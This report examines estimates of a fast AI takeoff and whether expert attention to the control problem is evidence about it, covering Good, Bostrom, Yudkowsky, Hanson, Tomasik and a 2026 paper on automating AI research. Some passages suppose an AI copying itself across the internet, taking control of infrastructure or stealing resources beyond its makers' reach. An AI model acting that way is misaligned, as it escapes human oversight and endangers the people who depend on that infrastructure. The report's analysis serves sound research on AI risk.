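# The probability of a fast AI takeoff, and whether expert attention to the control problem is evidence about it

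## What a fast takeoff is and what its probability refers to

In this report, a fast takeoff is a rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human ability to far beyond it within about a year. People who expect one usually do so because they think AI will by then have taken over the work of improving AI. In a gradual takeoff, the same rise takes years or decades, and the rest of society changes along the way. Published probabilities for a fast takeoff run from about 1% to well over half. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it arises because writers use the phrase "fast takeoff" for different events.

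### Good's argument and the control problem

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

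That proviso is an early statement of what researchers now call the control problem, which is how to make sure that AI more capable than people still does what people intend. James Barrat pointed out, in a book extract that Gizmodo published as *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, that writers who quote Good usually leave out the proviso. Two of the works discussed below still omit it, ending their quotation of Good's paragraph just before it.

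Good also attached a date. In a passage that organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good preserves, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. The date was wrong, though the argument does not depend on it. A more serious gap is that the argument contains no speed. It gives a reason to think each machine could improve on the last, and leaves open by how much and after how long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote the missing part as a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sets out:

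rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Good's loop increases optimization power, because the machine adds its own effort to that of its makers. If the remaining improvements also get harder to find, recalcitrance rises too, and the result could be an explosion, steady progress or a stall.

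### Four meanings of "fast takeoff"

The plainest meaning is **short calendar time**. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration into slow ones, which take decades or centuries, moderate ones, which take months or years, and fast ones, which take minutes, hours or days. A takeoff starts with a roughly human-level system and ends with what Bostrom called strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Duration matters because it limits how people can respond. If a takeoff lasts decades, governments can react and engineers can test each system before building a more powerful one, but nobody can do much in a few hours.

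Other writers kept the idea but changed the boundaries. For Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a fast takeoff could last days, weeks or months, and a slow one years or decades. They also allowed a different endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. A commenter on the forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* complained that one person uses "slow" to mean more than ten years and another uses it to mean more than six months. An eight-month takeoff would therefore be moderate for Bostrom, fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and slow for someone using the six-month threshold.

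Definitions also differ in when a takeoff starts. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Superintelligence follows one to twelve months later. The takeoff therefore lasts three to four years if it starts at the 20% mark, but at most a year if it starts at human-level AI. The model dates from January 2023 and its calendar dates have held up poorly, but the choice of starting point still matters. Tobias Baumann, another writer on the subject, doubted that such thresholds exist, since AI is likely to pass people in some domains long before others. Baumann proposed tracking how quickly the share of economic activity due to autonomous AI rises.

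A fast takeoff can also mean **a sudden jump above the earlier trend**. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Matthew Barnett, 2020) quotes a way to measure this from Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts. Her measure extends the past trend of some index of progress and compares a new advance with that line. The size of the jump is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If an index had been rising by 5 points a year and one new system added 50 at once, that would be a jump of ten years. Barnett defined "continuous takeoff" as the opposite case, in which powerful AI arrives roughly where the trend would have put it. He conceded that the choice of trend is a weakness. For example, someone who extended the eighteenth century's rate of technical progress into the nineteenth would have failed to predict the industrial revolution.

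This second meaning doesn't specify how long the rise takes. Alexander compared it to Mount Everest, where every point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives a more exact example, the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes. Over those fourteen doublings, the level rose smoothly by a factor of more than sixteen thousand. Most of the delay came from the 0.6% of neutrons that uranium releases late. If the same 1.0006 had held for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a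 second. Smooth growth can therefore be slow or extremely fast, depending on how long each cycle takes. Yudkowsky used the pile to illustrate feedback and said explicitly that he was not arguing that AI will behave like uranium.

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from a test proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and as fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even a "slow" takeoff would feel like an upheaval. A forum post on "slow" takeoff argued that a smooth takeoff might well finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one, because AI would help with AI research throughout, not only at the end. The test could also classify a takeoff as fast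 even though AI improved smoothly. This could happen if AI companies used their systems mainly for research, so that AI got far beyond human level before it had much effect on the wider economy.

The oldest dispute in the field was about another meaning, **one small project getting far ahead of everyone else**. Yudkowsky used "foom", or hard takeoff, for a scenario in which a single system improves itself until everyone else combined cannot control it. The economist Robin Hanson objected that abilities would not grow so unevenly between projects. But change is still extremely fast in his model of an economy run on machine intelligence, where world output doubles every few months without any runaway project. Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), makes the same distinction, between a single computer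 or group of computers becoming superintelligent by itself and AI transforming society as a whole. Tomasik suggested that how long the process takes may matter less in practice than whether a few developers will decide how it turns out. The different meanings are easy to confuse, and the abstract of Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) combines the trend question with the question of who is ahead by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous, distributed acceleration.

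Most recent work is about **a self-sustaining loop in AI research**, the meaning closest to Good's. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides this into three loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or uses robots to build more chips. Each loop has its own delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a new chip design into factories and printing a large stock takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. An explosion driven by software alone, with the stock of chips fixed, could therefore be the most sudden. The paper deliberately sets no minimum speed of progress for an intelligence explosion.

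They did estimate whether progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the work in a given loop, which happens if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the output. They put the probability at about 50% for software alone, about 75% with chip design added, and about 90% with chip production as well. The estimates rise as the process becomes more gradual, so it would be a mistake to quote the 90%, which is for the slowest version, as the probability of a fast takeoff.

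### What the percentages are conditional on

Those three figures also apply only after full automation, when AI already does all the relevant work, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war. Davidson and colleagues add that the chance is lower when all things are considered. Most published figures for a fast takeoff are likewise conditional probabilities. They give the chance of a fast takeoff if something else has already happened, for example if human-level AI exists or AI can do all the research at a leading company. An unconditional probability has to include the chance that the condition is never met.

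Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by some date, and a 60% chance of a fast takeoff if it is. The chance that both happen is

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, or 30%.

This 30% is the whole chance of a fast takeoff only if one cannot happen any other way. Suppose the forecaster also gives a 10% chance of a fast takeoff if automation misses the date, perhaps because it could still arrive later. That adds 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 points, for a total of 35%. The same beliefs therefore give 60%, 30% and 35%, and a newspaper could report any of these as "the chance of a fast takeoff". The total can also change when the forecaster's view of what happens after automation does not. If good news from the laboratories raises the chance of automation by the date from 50% to 80%, the 30% becomes 48%.

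Forecasts of dates also need to specify the event. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the revised forecasts of November 2026, listed several events that people may be forecasting: a system with given abilities, an effect on the physical world, the point when humans are in practice out of the research loop, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, or a visible takeover by AI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two milestones, both defined by abilities. A Superhuman AI Researcher could take over all parts of AI research, though not necessarily other kinds of work. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work. As Mowshowitz reports, the group's forecasters all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that the stronger system arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial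 deliberate slowdown. Takeoff speed would be the time between the two milestones, which neither forecast gives.

Some famous disagreements shrink once we distinguish which event each probability refers to and what it is conditional on. Hanson has put the chance of a small project outrunning the world at about 1%. A model published by Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, gives about 60% for a fast software loop once AI research is fully automated. One person could hold both views. For example, again with invented numbers, AI research might become fully automated in fifty of a hundred equally likely futures, and the software loop might run fast in thirty of those fifty. In twenty-nine of the thirty, the loop runs inside a few very large companies that stay close behind one another, and in the remaining one, a small project outruns the world. The fast loop then has a probability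 of 60% given automation, and the runaway small project has an unconditional probability of 1%. Hanson may well reject the 60% on other grounds, but accepting the 1% does not require rejecting it.

A person's label can mislead readers about how likely that person thinks a fast takeoff is. Christiano became the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, but according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

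### The second question: expert attention

Good's proviso also raises the question of how many people are working on the control problem before a takeoff, which matters if a fast takeoff would leave little time to correct mistakes. Expert attention here means the share of AI researchers, papers, money or computing power that goes to that problem. Someone might infer from a small share that the people who know AI best may not expect a dangerous takeoff, or from a large share that they may have seen something alarming.

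The history Tomasik recounts gives some reason for caution about treating expert attention as evidence of a fast takeoff. Good remarked in 1982 that little had been written about ethical machines because "the urgent drives out the important", an explanation unrelated to how likely an intelligence explosion is. In 2014 Bostrom's book set off a wave of discussion that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates joined, and almost every major news outlet took up AI risk. Tomasik had expected the topic to become prominent eventually but was surprised by how early it happened. The computer scientist Stuart Russell expected attention to grow for another reason. He thought that as AI matured, control would become as central to it as containing the reaction is to nuclear fusion research.

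Russell describes expert attention to the control problem as a response to progress in AI, and it may follow that progress closely or lag far behind. Attention could also be evidence about takeoff, if experts choose what to work on based on something they know about its likelihood. It may also affect the outcome, since more work on control could make the same takeoff less dangerous or lead companies and governments to slow it down. The second question is how far each of these is true, and in particular whether the amount of attention should change anyone's estimate of how likely a fast takeoff is.

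## The case that a fast takeoff is likely

Anyone who thinks a fast takeoff is likely needs a reason, which Good did not give, to expect each round of improvement to be large and to follow soon after the last. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in late 2008, and Yudkowsky set out his side more fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the argument its best-known form. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes a narrower version of it. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

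### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky uses k for the amount of further improvement an AI can make to itself from each unit of improvement. The name comes from the number Fermi used to determine whether a neutron would produce more than one successor. Suppose an improvement worth one unit lets the AI find further improvements worth half a unit, those lead to another quarter, and so on. Then k is 0.5, the gains add up to two units, and progress stops. If k is above 1, each round brings more improvement than the one before. A fast takeoff also requires short rounds, and Yudkowsky expects the AI to keep them short by rewriting its own software or renting existing computers instead of waiting for new chip factories.

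People who expect k to stay below 1 point out that most hard problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Others expect k to be just above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, so AI would raise the growth rate gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly that view to Hanson, but he expects k to be well above 1.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, and it worked in much the same way throughout the period when apes were evolving into people. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder to find than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer. By his figures, about 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and *Homo erectus*, but only about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern people. Brains only roughly quadrupled in size, so he thinks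 most of the gain came from better organisation. Brains also grew as they became more efficient, although they could have shrunk and done the same work on less food. The benefits of extra thinking apparently continued to justify the energy it required, even though the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy.

Natural selection improved the brain from outside, but a self-improving AI would improve itself, and its efforts would become more powerful as it improved. Yudkowsky reasons that if steady selection produced steady gains, an AI's growing efforts should produce accelerating ones. He expects few AIs to improve themselves at a moderate pace for long. He expects most to either stall for lack of ability, as every AI had when he wrote, or begin improving rapidly.

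The obvious weak point is the assumption of steady selection pressure. Evolution was not selecting mainly for intelligence, and the emphasis may have shifted. Once early humans competed largely by outwitting one another, selection could have concentrated on the brain. The last 1.8 million years might then contain far more selection for intelligence than the 3.2 million before them, with each unit of selection achieving less. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* also pointed out that it is hard to know how selection for intelligence changed.

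Yudkowsky agrees that the pressure almost certainly rose, and answers with population genetics. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, that takes about

2 ln(N) / s generations

in a population of N. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time grows to about 8,750 generations. So if mutations for better brains had brought steeply shrinking benefits, the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped.

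This calculation limits how far the benefit of intelligence to reproduction could have fallen, which is not the same as its benefit to thinking. A person only slightly cleverer than their rivals may get most of the rewards. Yudkowsky admits that sexual selection could have worked this way, and that an AI trying to solve a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better. The fossil record therefore counts against the most pessimistic view, on which each gain in intelligence is exponentially harder to achieve than the last, but it is weak evidence that k is far above 1.

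Another reply is that the biggest gains in human history can happen only once. People, unlike chimpanzees, went to the moon largely because they can talk, write and build on what others have learned. An AI that has inherited human knowledge already has the benefit of those gains. Yudkowsky doubts that humans are close to exhausting the gains from sharing knowledge, since nobody can copy a skill directly from one head to another. He also concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

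Yudkowsky expects building minds to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, because engineers can plan ahead and have reached designs that evolution almost never found, such as the freely turning wheel. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because most of the evolution needed to produce a human mind had happened by the time of *Homo erectus*. If it did happen, the one explanation he allows is that engineers might have matched the abilities of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain. Current AI looks rather like that, since Chan and colleagues describe systems that sometimes beat human experts at research yet fail debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

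Yudkowsky emphatically believes that AI will take off rapidly, but he gives no probability. He argues that researchers keep trying new combinations of cleverer algorithms and more computing power, and none had set off an intelligence explosion, so the chance that the very next one will must be much less than 50%. He puts the chance that some such attempt succeeds over the coming decades much higher, again without a figure.

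### The gap between a dull and a brilliant mind

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* gives a reason to think people might get little warning. It places the "village idiot" and Einstein almost together on a scale of intelligence, with a mouse and a chimpanzee below them and a great deal of empty space above. In everyday life the two men seem to be at opposite ends of the scale, but both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brains differ far less from each other than from a chimpanzee's. If this scale is right, an AI that improves steadily will look stupid for a long time and then pass through the whole human range quickly.

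The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up with science fiction about planet-sized minds, and admitted that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy. That does not answer Hofstadter, who may have been thinking of what people can achieve rather than how their brains are built, and the village idiot and Einstein are very far apart in what they can achieve.

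But if Hofstadter is right about achievement and Yudkowsky is right about anatomy, small changes in design make an enormous difference to what a mind can do, which would be evidence for high returns on improving AI. Yudkowsky uses the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was nowhere near twice the average size but who did far more than twice as much scientific work as the average person.

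There is now some evidence on how long an AI takes to cross the human range. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could complete only seconds-long AI research tasks in 2023, and can now complete tasks that take human experts hours to days. Task length is an imperfect measure of intelligence, and the systems are still uneven in ability. Still, the crossing has taken about three years and is not over. That is fast by historical standards, but it gives more warning than a picture of the human range as two almost touching points suggests.

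### Bostrom's rate equation

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion from his equation, which divides optimization power (the effort put into improving a system) by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further). Takeoff is fast if, around human level, optimization power rises while recalcitrance falls or stays constant.

He saw several reasons recalcitrance might be low at that point. A single missing insight might be holding back a system whose other parts are ready, so that finding it would improve the whole system at once. A machine that has just learned to read with understanding could absorb everything on the internet. Its owners could also buy many times more hardware.

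Optimization power should rise at the same time, at first because success attracts money and researchers. The system later reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, Good's loop drives most progress.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes out a simple version. Let I be the system's intelligence, b the effort that people put in, aI the effort that the system puts in, and R a constant recalcitrance. Then

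dI/dt = (aI + b) / R.

While b is much larger than aI, intelligence rises in nearly a straight line. Well beyond crossover, the point where aI equals b, growth is exponential and intelligence doubles every 0.69 × R/a units of time. Benthall treats exponential growth as an intelligence explosion, but the world economy also grows exponentially, at a few percent a year. A fast takeoff also requires a doubling time that is short or keeps getting shorter, and we can't tell from the equation whether either condition holds until someone measures its terms.

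Benthall's main objection is that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, may rise with intelligence because the system makes the easy discoveries first. If optimization power and recalcitrance both grow in proportion to intelligence, a system twice as intelligent applies twice the effort to a problem twice as hard, so it improves no faster than before and its intelligence grows linearly, without an explosion.

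Benthall also tries to show that recalcitrance will be high, using prediction as a test case. A system that predicts by updating probabilities on evidence can calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions or collect better data. Its calculations cannot become more than perfectly accurate or run faster than its hardware allows. It can improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data, which have to come from outside the system. Benthall concludes that a system cannot undergo an intelligence explosion just by rewriting itself.

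Benthall's argument, which he calls less than decisive, is a good one against a system cut off from the outside world. But it does not establish how far today's systems are from those ceilings, and Bostrom's machine could acquire hardware and run experiments. Some of the data also need not come from observing the world. Chan and colleagues note that models in mathematics and programming now generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed, but expect fields such as biology to depend more on slow and costly feedback from experiments.

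The comments on *Superintelligence 6* raise a sharper objection to Bostrom's sources of easy improvement. If reading the internet or buying more hardware helps so much, developers will have done both long before their system reaches human level, so those gains will not be left to speed up progress from that point. One commenter answered that an AI below some threshold might be unable to read at all, and that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources beyond its makers' reach. The critics have turned out to be right about the internet, at least. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of online text while the models were still far below human level in most respects, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that by 2028 the supply of such text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

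The remaining argument is that optimization power will rise, but according to the same discussion, this argument lacks numbers. Interest in particular technologies often increases without any project coming to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, and that he could not exclude a slow one. He gave no percentage, and his "moderate" takeoffs can last longer than a year.

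### Speed and copying

Computers have advantages that brains lack, whatever the returns on better algorithms. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading guide, lists Bostrom's examples. Electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. People can edit a digital mind without damaging it and copy it as many times as their hardware allows, and some kinds of AI could share memories.

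Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess match to illustrate the value of being able to copy skills. Garry Kasparov played the rest of the world over the internet. More than fifty thousand people took part, choosing their moves by majority vote. The World Team played much better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after four months. If the team's members had been AIs, they could have copied the skill of the strongest player into all the others. It later emerged that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and Yudkowsky concedes that this weakens the example considerably.

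Chan and colleagues estimate that copying could give OpenAI alone the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. The leading companies now employ a few thousand. The calculation starts from an estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models.

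More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress, though. Yudkowsky himself thinks human science scales very badly with the number of scientists, and that an extra decade is worth much more than extra staff. He mostly blames human institutions, which would not hold back copies of one AI. But if the cause is that each discovery depends on an earlier one, millions of copies would have the same problem. They would still think faster than people, which would shorten the wait between discoveries unless the wait is for an experiment.

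Thinking twice as fast would help astronomers little, because they would still have to wait for time on a telescope. Yudkowsky answered that some problems can be solved by thought alone. His favourite example was predicting the shapes of proteins, after which he expected an AI to build molecular machines very soon. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins. It has been very useful to biologists, but it has not led to molecular machines of the kind he had in mind. Faster thinking would help AI research more, because so much of that work takes place on computers.

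### Why the 2026 paper singles out software

Chan and colleagues build their case on that difference. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on one that better software alone could drive, partly because software improvements feed back fastest and partly because AI is rapidly getting better at making them. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

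The central quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The paper cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. To see what such values imply, let A be the quality of the software and E the research effort:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements get as software improves. Once AI does all the research, research effort E grows in proportion to the software level A. Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

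Across the three areas, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The equation also makes Bostrom's two terms measurable. Optimization power corresponds to E^λ and recalcitrance to A^(β−1), which barely rises as A grows when β is 1.01. For growth to flatten into Benthall's straight line, β would have to be about 2.4, which would make r about 0.6. Ho and Whitfill's three 90% intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the second includes 0.6. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow down after full automation.

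The calculation cannot hold for long. If every doubling took 76% as long as the one before, all the doublings after the ninth would together take less than two months, and software would become infinitely good about nineteen months after full automation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit and that r must eventually fall below 1. They say nobody knows how much progress is possible before that happens.

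They also acknowledge limits in the data. The estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

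Even a high r would not settle the matter, because other things could slow the loop:

- Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether they do.
- A few tasks that AI cannot do might hold up the rest. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this, but there are no measurements of which tasks will remain.
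- Long training runs could set the pace. Companies can keep improving an existing model in the meantime, though it is unclear how far that can go.

The paper's strongest evidence concerns diminishing returns, and the paper calls even that evidence limited. It concludes that there is a coherent path to a software-driven explosion that fits the existing evidence, but that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start one.

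They give numerical ranges for r but no probability that the explosion will happen. They write only that the evidence suggests it "could" happen and that automation "might soon" trigger it. Their firmest forecast is that AI is on track to meet the condition for an explosion by automating most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. One of the 22 authors, Davidson, has elsewhere given percentages for what would follow full automation, and the AI Futures Project attaches percentages to its 2026 forecasts, but neither set of figures can be attributed to Hinton, Bengio, Clark or Pachocki.

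## The case that a fast takeoff is unlikely

The economist Robin Hanson was for years the best-known sceptic about fast takeoffs. He accepts that AI will one day be a large part of the economy, but doubts that any one project could find an improvement big enough to put it ahead of everyone else. Later sceptics have focused more on delays and diminishing returns inside AI research, partly because the largest AI companies now publish some data about how they work.

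### Hanson on small innovations

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few large advances. He argues that most progress is not lumpy, drawing largely on evidence from outside AI. Most academic papers get few citations, and the few very highly cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of the total. This pattern hardly varies between fields or periods. In records of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, the biggest jumps likewise make up only a small part of the overall improvement. Even a big insight usually needs many small ones before it works, which spreads out its effect.

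Hanson expects the same of intelligence, because he thinks a mind is mostly a collection of tools that each suit a limited range of tasks. If so, improving a mind means improving many tools, and no single discovery accounts for most of the improvement. He also thinks research on human origins shows that language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain, without any clear difference in its architecture. Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. Modest changes to ape brains eventually made moon landings possible, which suggests to him that improving a mind enormously increases what it can do. Hanson says that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his view.

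Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk collects related arguments about how much a single project would have to do. Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, wrote that he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. To learn much better than its rivals, a project would have to improve at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Anders Sandberg adds that as knowledge grows, a project needs specialists in more areas, so a small group would have to become a large one to cover them. J. Storrs Hall argues that an AI trying to become a superpower alone would have to outpace the whole world economy, and would do better to specialise and sell its services.

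Sandberg's point is weaker if the AI can supply its own specialists. The millions of copies that Chan and colleagues describe could cover many fields without new hires. But a group with few employees would need an enormous number of chips to run them, so it is unlikely to be Hanson's tiny project.

Lumpiness also affects how much warning people would get. Hanson's example is a technology that is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, it has a 1-in-200 chance of arriving next year, which he agrees would be high enough to justify acting now. If it depends on many small advances, their delays average out, and it takes two centuries, give or take perhaps 10%.

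Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, an estimate that now looks too long. Seven years later, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Hanson's claim about lumpiness has held up better. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Anthropic's models could complete software tasks of a little under an hour in early 2025 and tasks of more than a working day by mid-2026. This improvement came through a series of models, while other companies were improving theirs.

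But progress in small steps can still be very fast, as Fermi's reactor showed. Hanson's evidence therefore counts against a sudden jump and against a small project overtaking the rest of the world, but it is much less relevant to how fast a large company's AI could improve.

### The source of the "about 1%"

The 1% estimate attributed to Hanson is second-hand. In early online discussions, one contributor reported that Hanson gave about a 1% chance to an AI being able to "foom" and destroy the world. A clarification attached to the report describes a much narrower event, in which a very small group builds an AI that starts with a millionth or less of the world economy and grows fast enough to take over.

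That leaves out AI built by large companies or governments, as well as wars over AI and competition between AIs that destroys everything people value. Including those, and counting software copies of human brains as AI, Hanson reportedly put the risk between 1% and 50%.

Other details are uncertain too. Some people in the discussions quoted the figure as less than 1%. One described Hanson's estimate as the chance of a hard takeoff if someone creates a self-improving AI, which would make it conditional. Another recalled that when the figure came up during a visit, Hanson doubted he had ever given it. In the 2019 interview he says only that foom "wasn't a zero probability scenario" and that Yudkowsky and others overestimated it.

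It would be safer to say that people have attributed about 1% to Hanson for a runaway small project.

### Tomasik's case for a gradual takeoff

Tomasik leaned towards Yudkowsky's view for a long time, partly out of respect for him. In early 2014 a friend objected that human-level minds need a lot of computing power, so advances would come slowly and spread through society instead of staying with one team. After reading more of the AI literature, Tomasik came to think his friend was probably right.

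Tomasik argues that even someone who had the perfect algorithm for general AI would still need vast hardware, or approximations that take time to find, and probably both. This bears directly on Bostrom's suggestion that a single missing insight might be holding back an otherwise finished system. Tomasik's example is AIXI(tl), a design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that is optimal in theory, but that most researchers consider useless for building general AI because running it would take an astronomical amount of computation. In Tomasik's experience, the choice of algorithm also matters less than the data, and processing more data takes more hardware.

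Tomasik thinks human evolution was gradual in that no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. That is surely true, but it describes only the size of each step. Each step took a generation, roughly twenty years or more, whereas an AI company can release several models in a year.

Tomasik does not consider a gradual takeoff safe. He finds it more plausible that an AI of roughly human ability would spread copies of itself over the internet and take control of infrastructure than that a single system would rapidly improve itself to superintelligence. Even in a gradual takeoff, people would eventually be unable to keep up with AI thinking and would have to hand control to something faster.

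### Bottlenecks

Hardware is one example of a more general limit on speed. A process with several necessary steps cannot run much faster than its slowest step allows. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster. That part now takes less than a day, but people still need ten days for the rest, so the whole project runs about nine times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would run only ten times faster.

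Research at AI companies has many such steps. The Hindustan Times article notes that it might be some time before AI can negotiate the purchase of a collection of undigitised scientific papers. In OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains that tasks like these will take up more of researchers' time as AI does the rest. Computing power for experiments could also become a tighter limit.

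Getting training data may be another slow step outside fields such as mathematics, where AI can check its own answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need new methods to learn as much from each example as people do.

People who expect a fast takeoff can reply that AI can learn to speed up steps that were once bottlenecks. Designing new algorithms seemed relatively safe from automation until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it. And in the example above, research still runs nine times faster, which would fit nine years of progress into one. Bottlenecks rule out a fast takeoff only if the steps that AI cannot speed up are, and remain, a large share of the work. If they were half of it, research could never run more than twice as fast.

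Bottlenecks slow each trip round the loop. Diminishing returns reduce what each trip achieves, and a blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, shows how severe the effect could be. Its author finds it very plausible that designing machines has the same kind of diminishing returns as chess, where each extra gain needs far more computation than the last. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then after a time T

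intelligence ≈ T × log(T), up to a constant.

Between T = 1,000 and T = 100,000, this grows about 167-fold, compared with 100-fold for a straight line. Self-improvement would continue throughout, but without an explosion. However, this result depends entirely on the chess comparison, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for AI research suggest much better returns.

Models where software becomes infinitely good, such as Chan and colleagues', have another weakness. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this kind of growth requires the time for each cycle of improvement to fall rapidly towards zero. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If each new generation of AI takes three months, and successive generations multiply some measure of ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, that measure is 1,024 times higher after a year.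 Most people would call that a fast takeoff, so Ord's result makes infinite growth less believable without making a fast takeoff much less likely.

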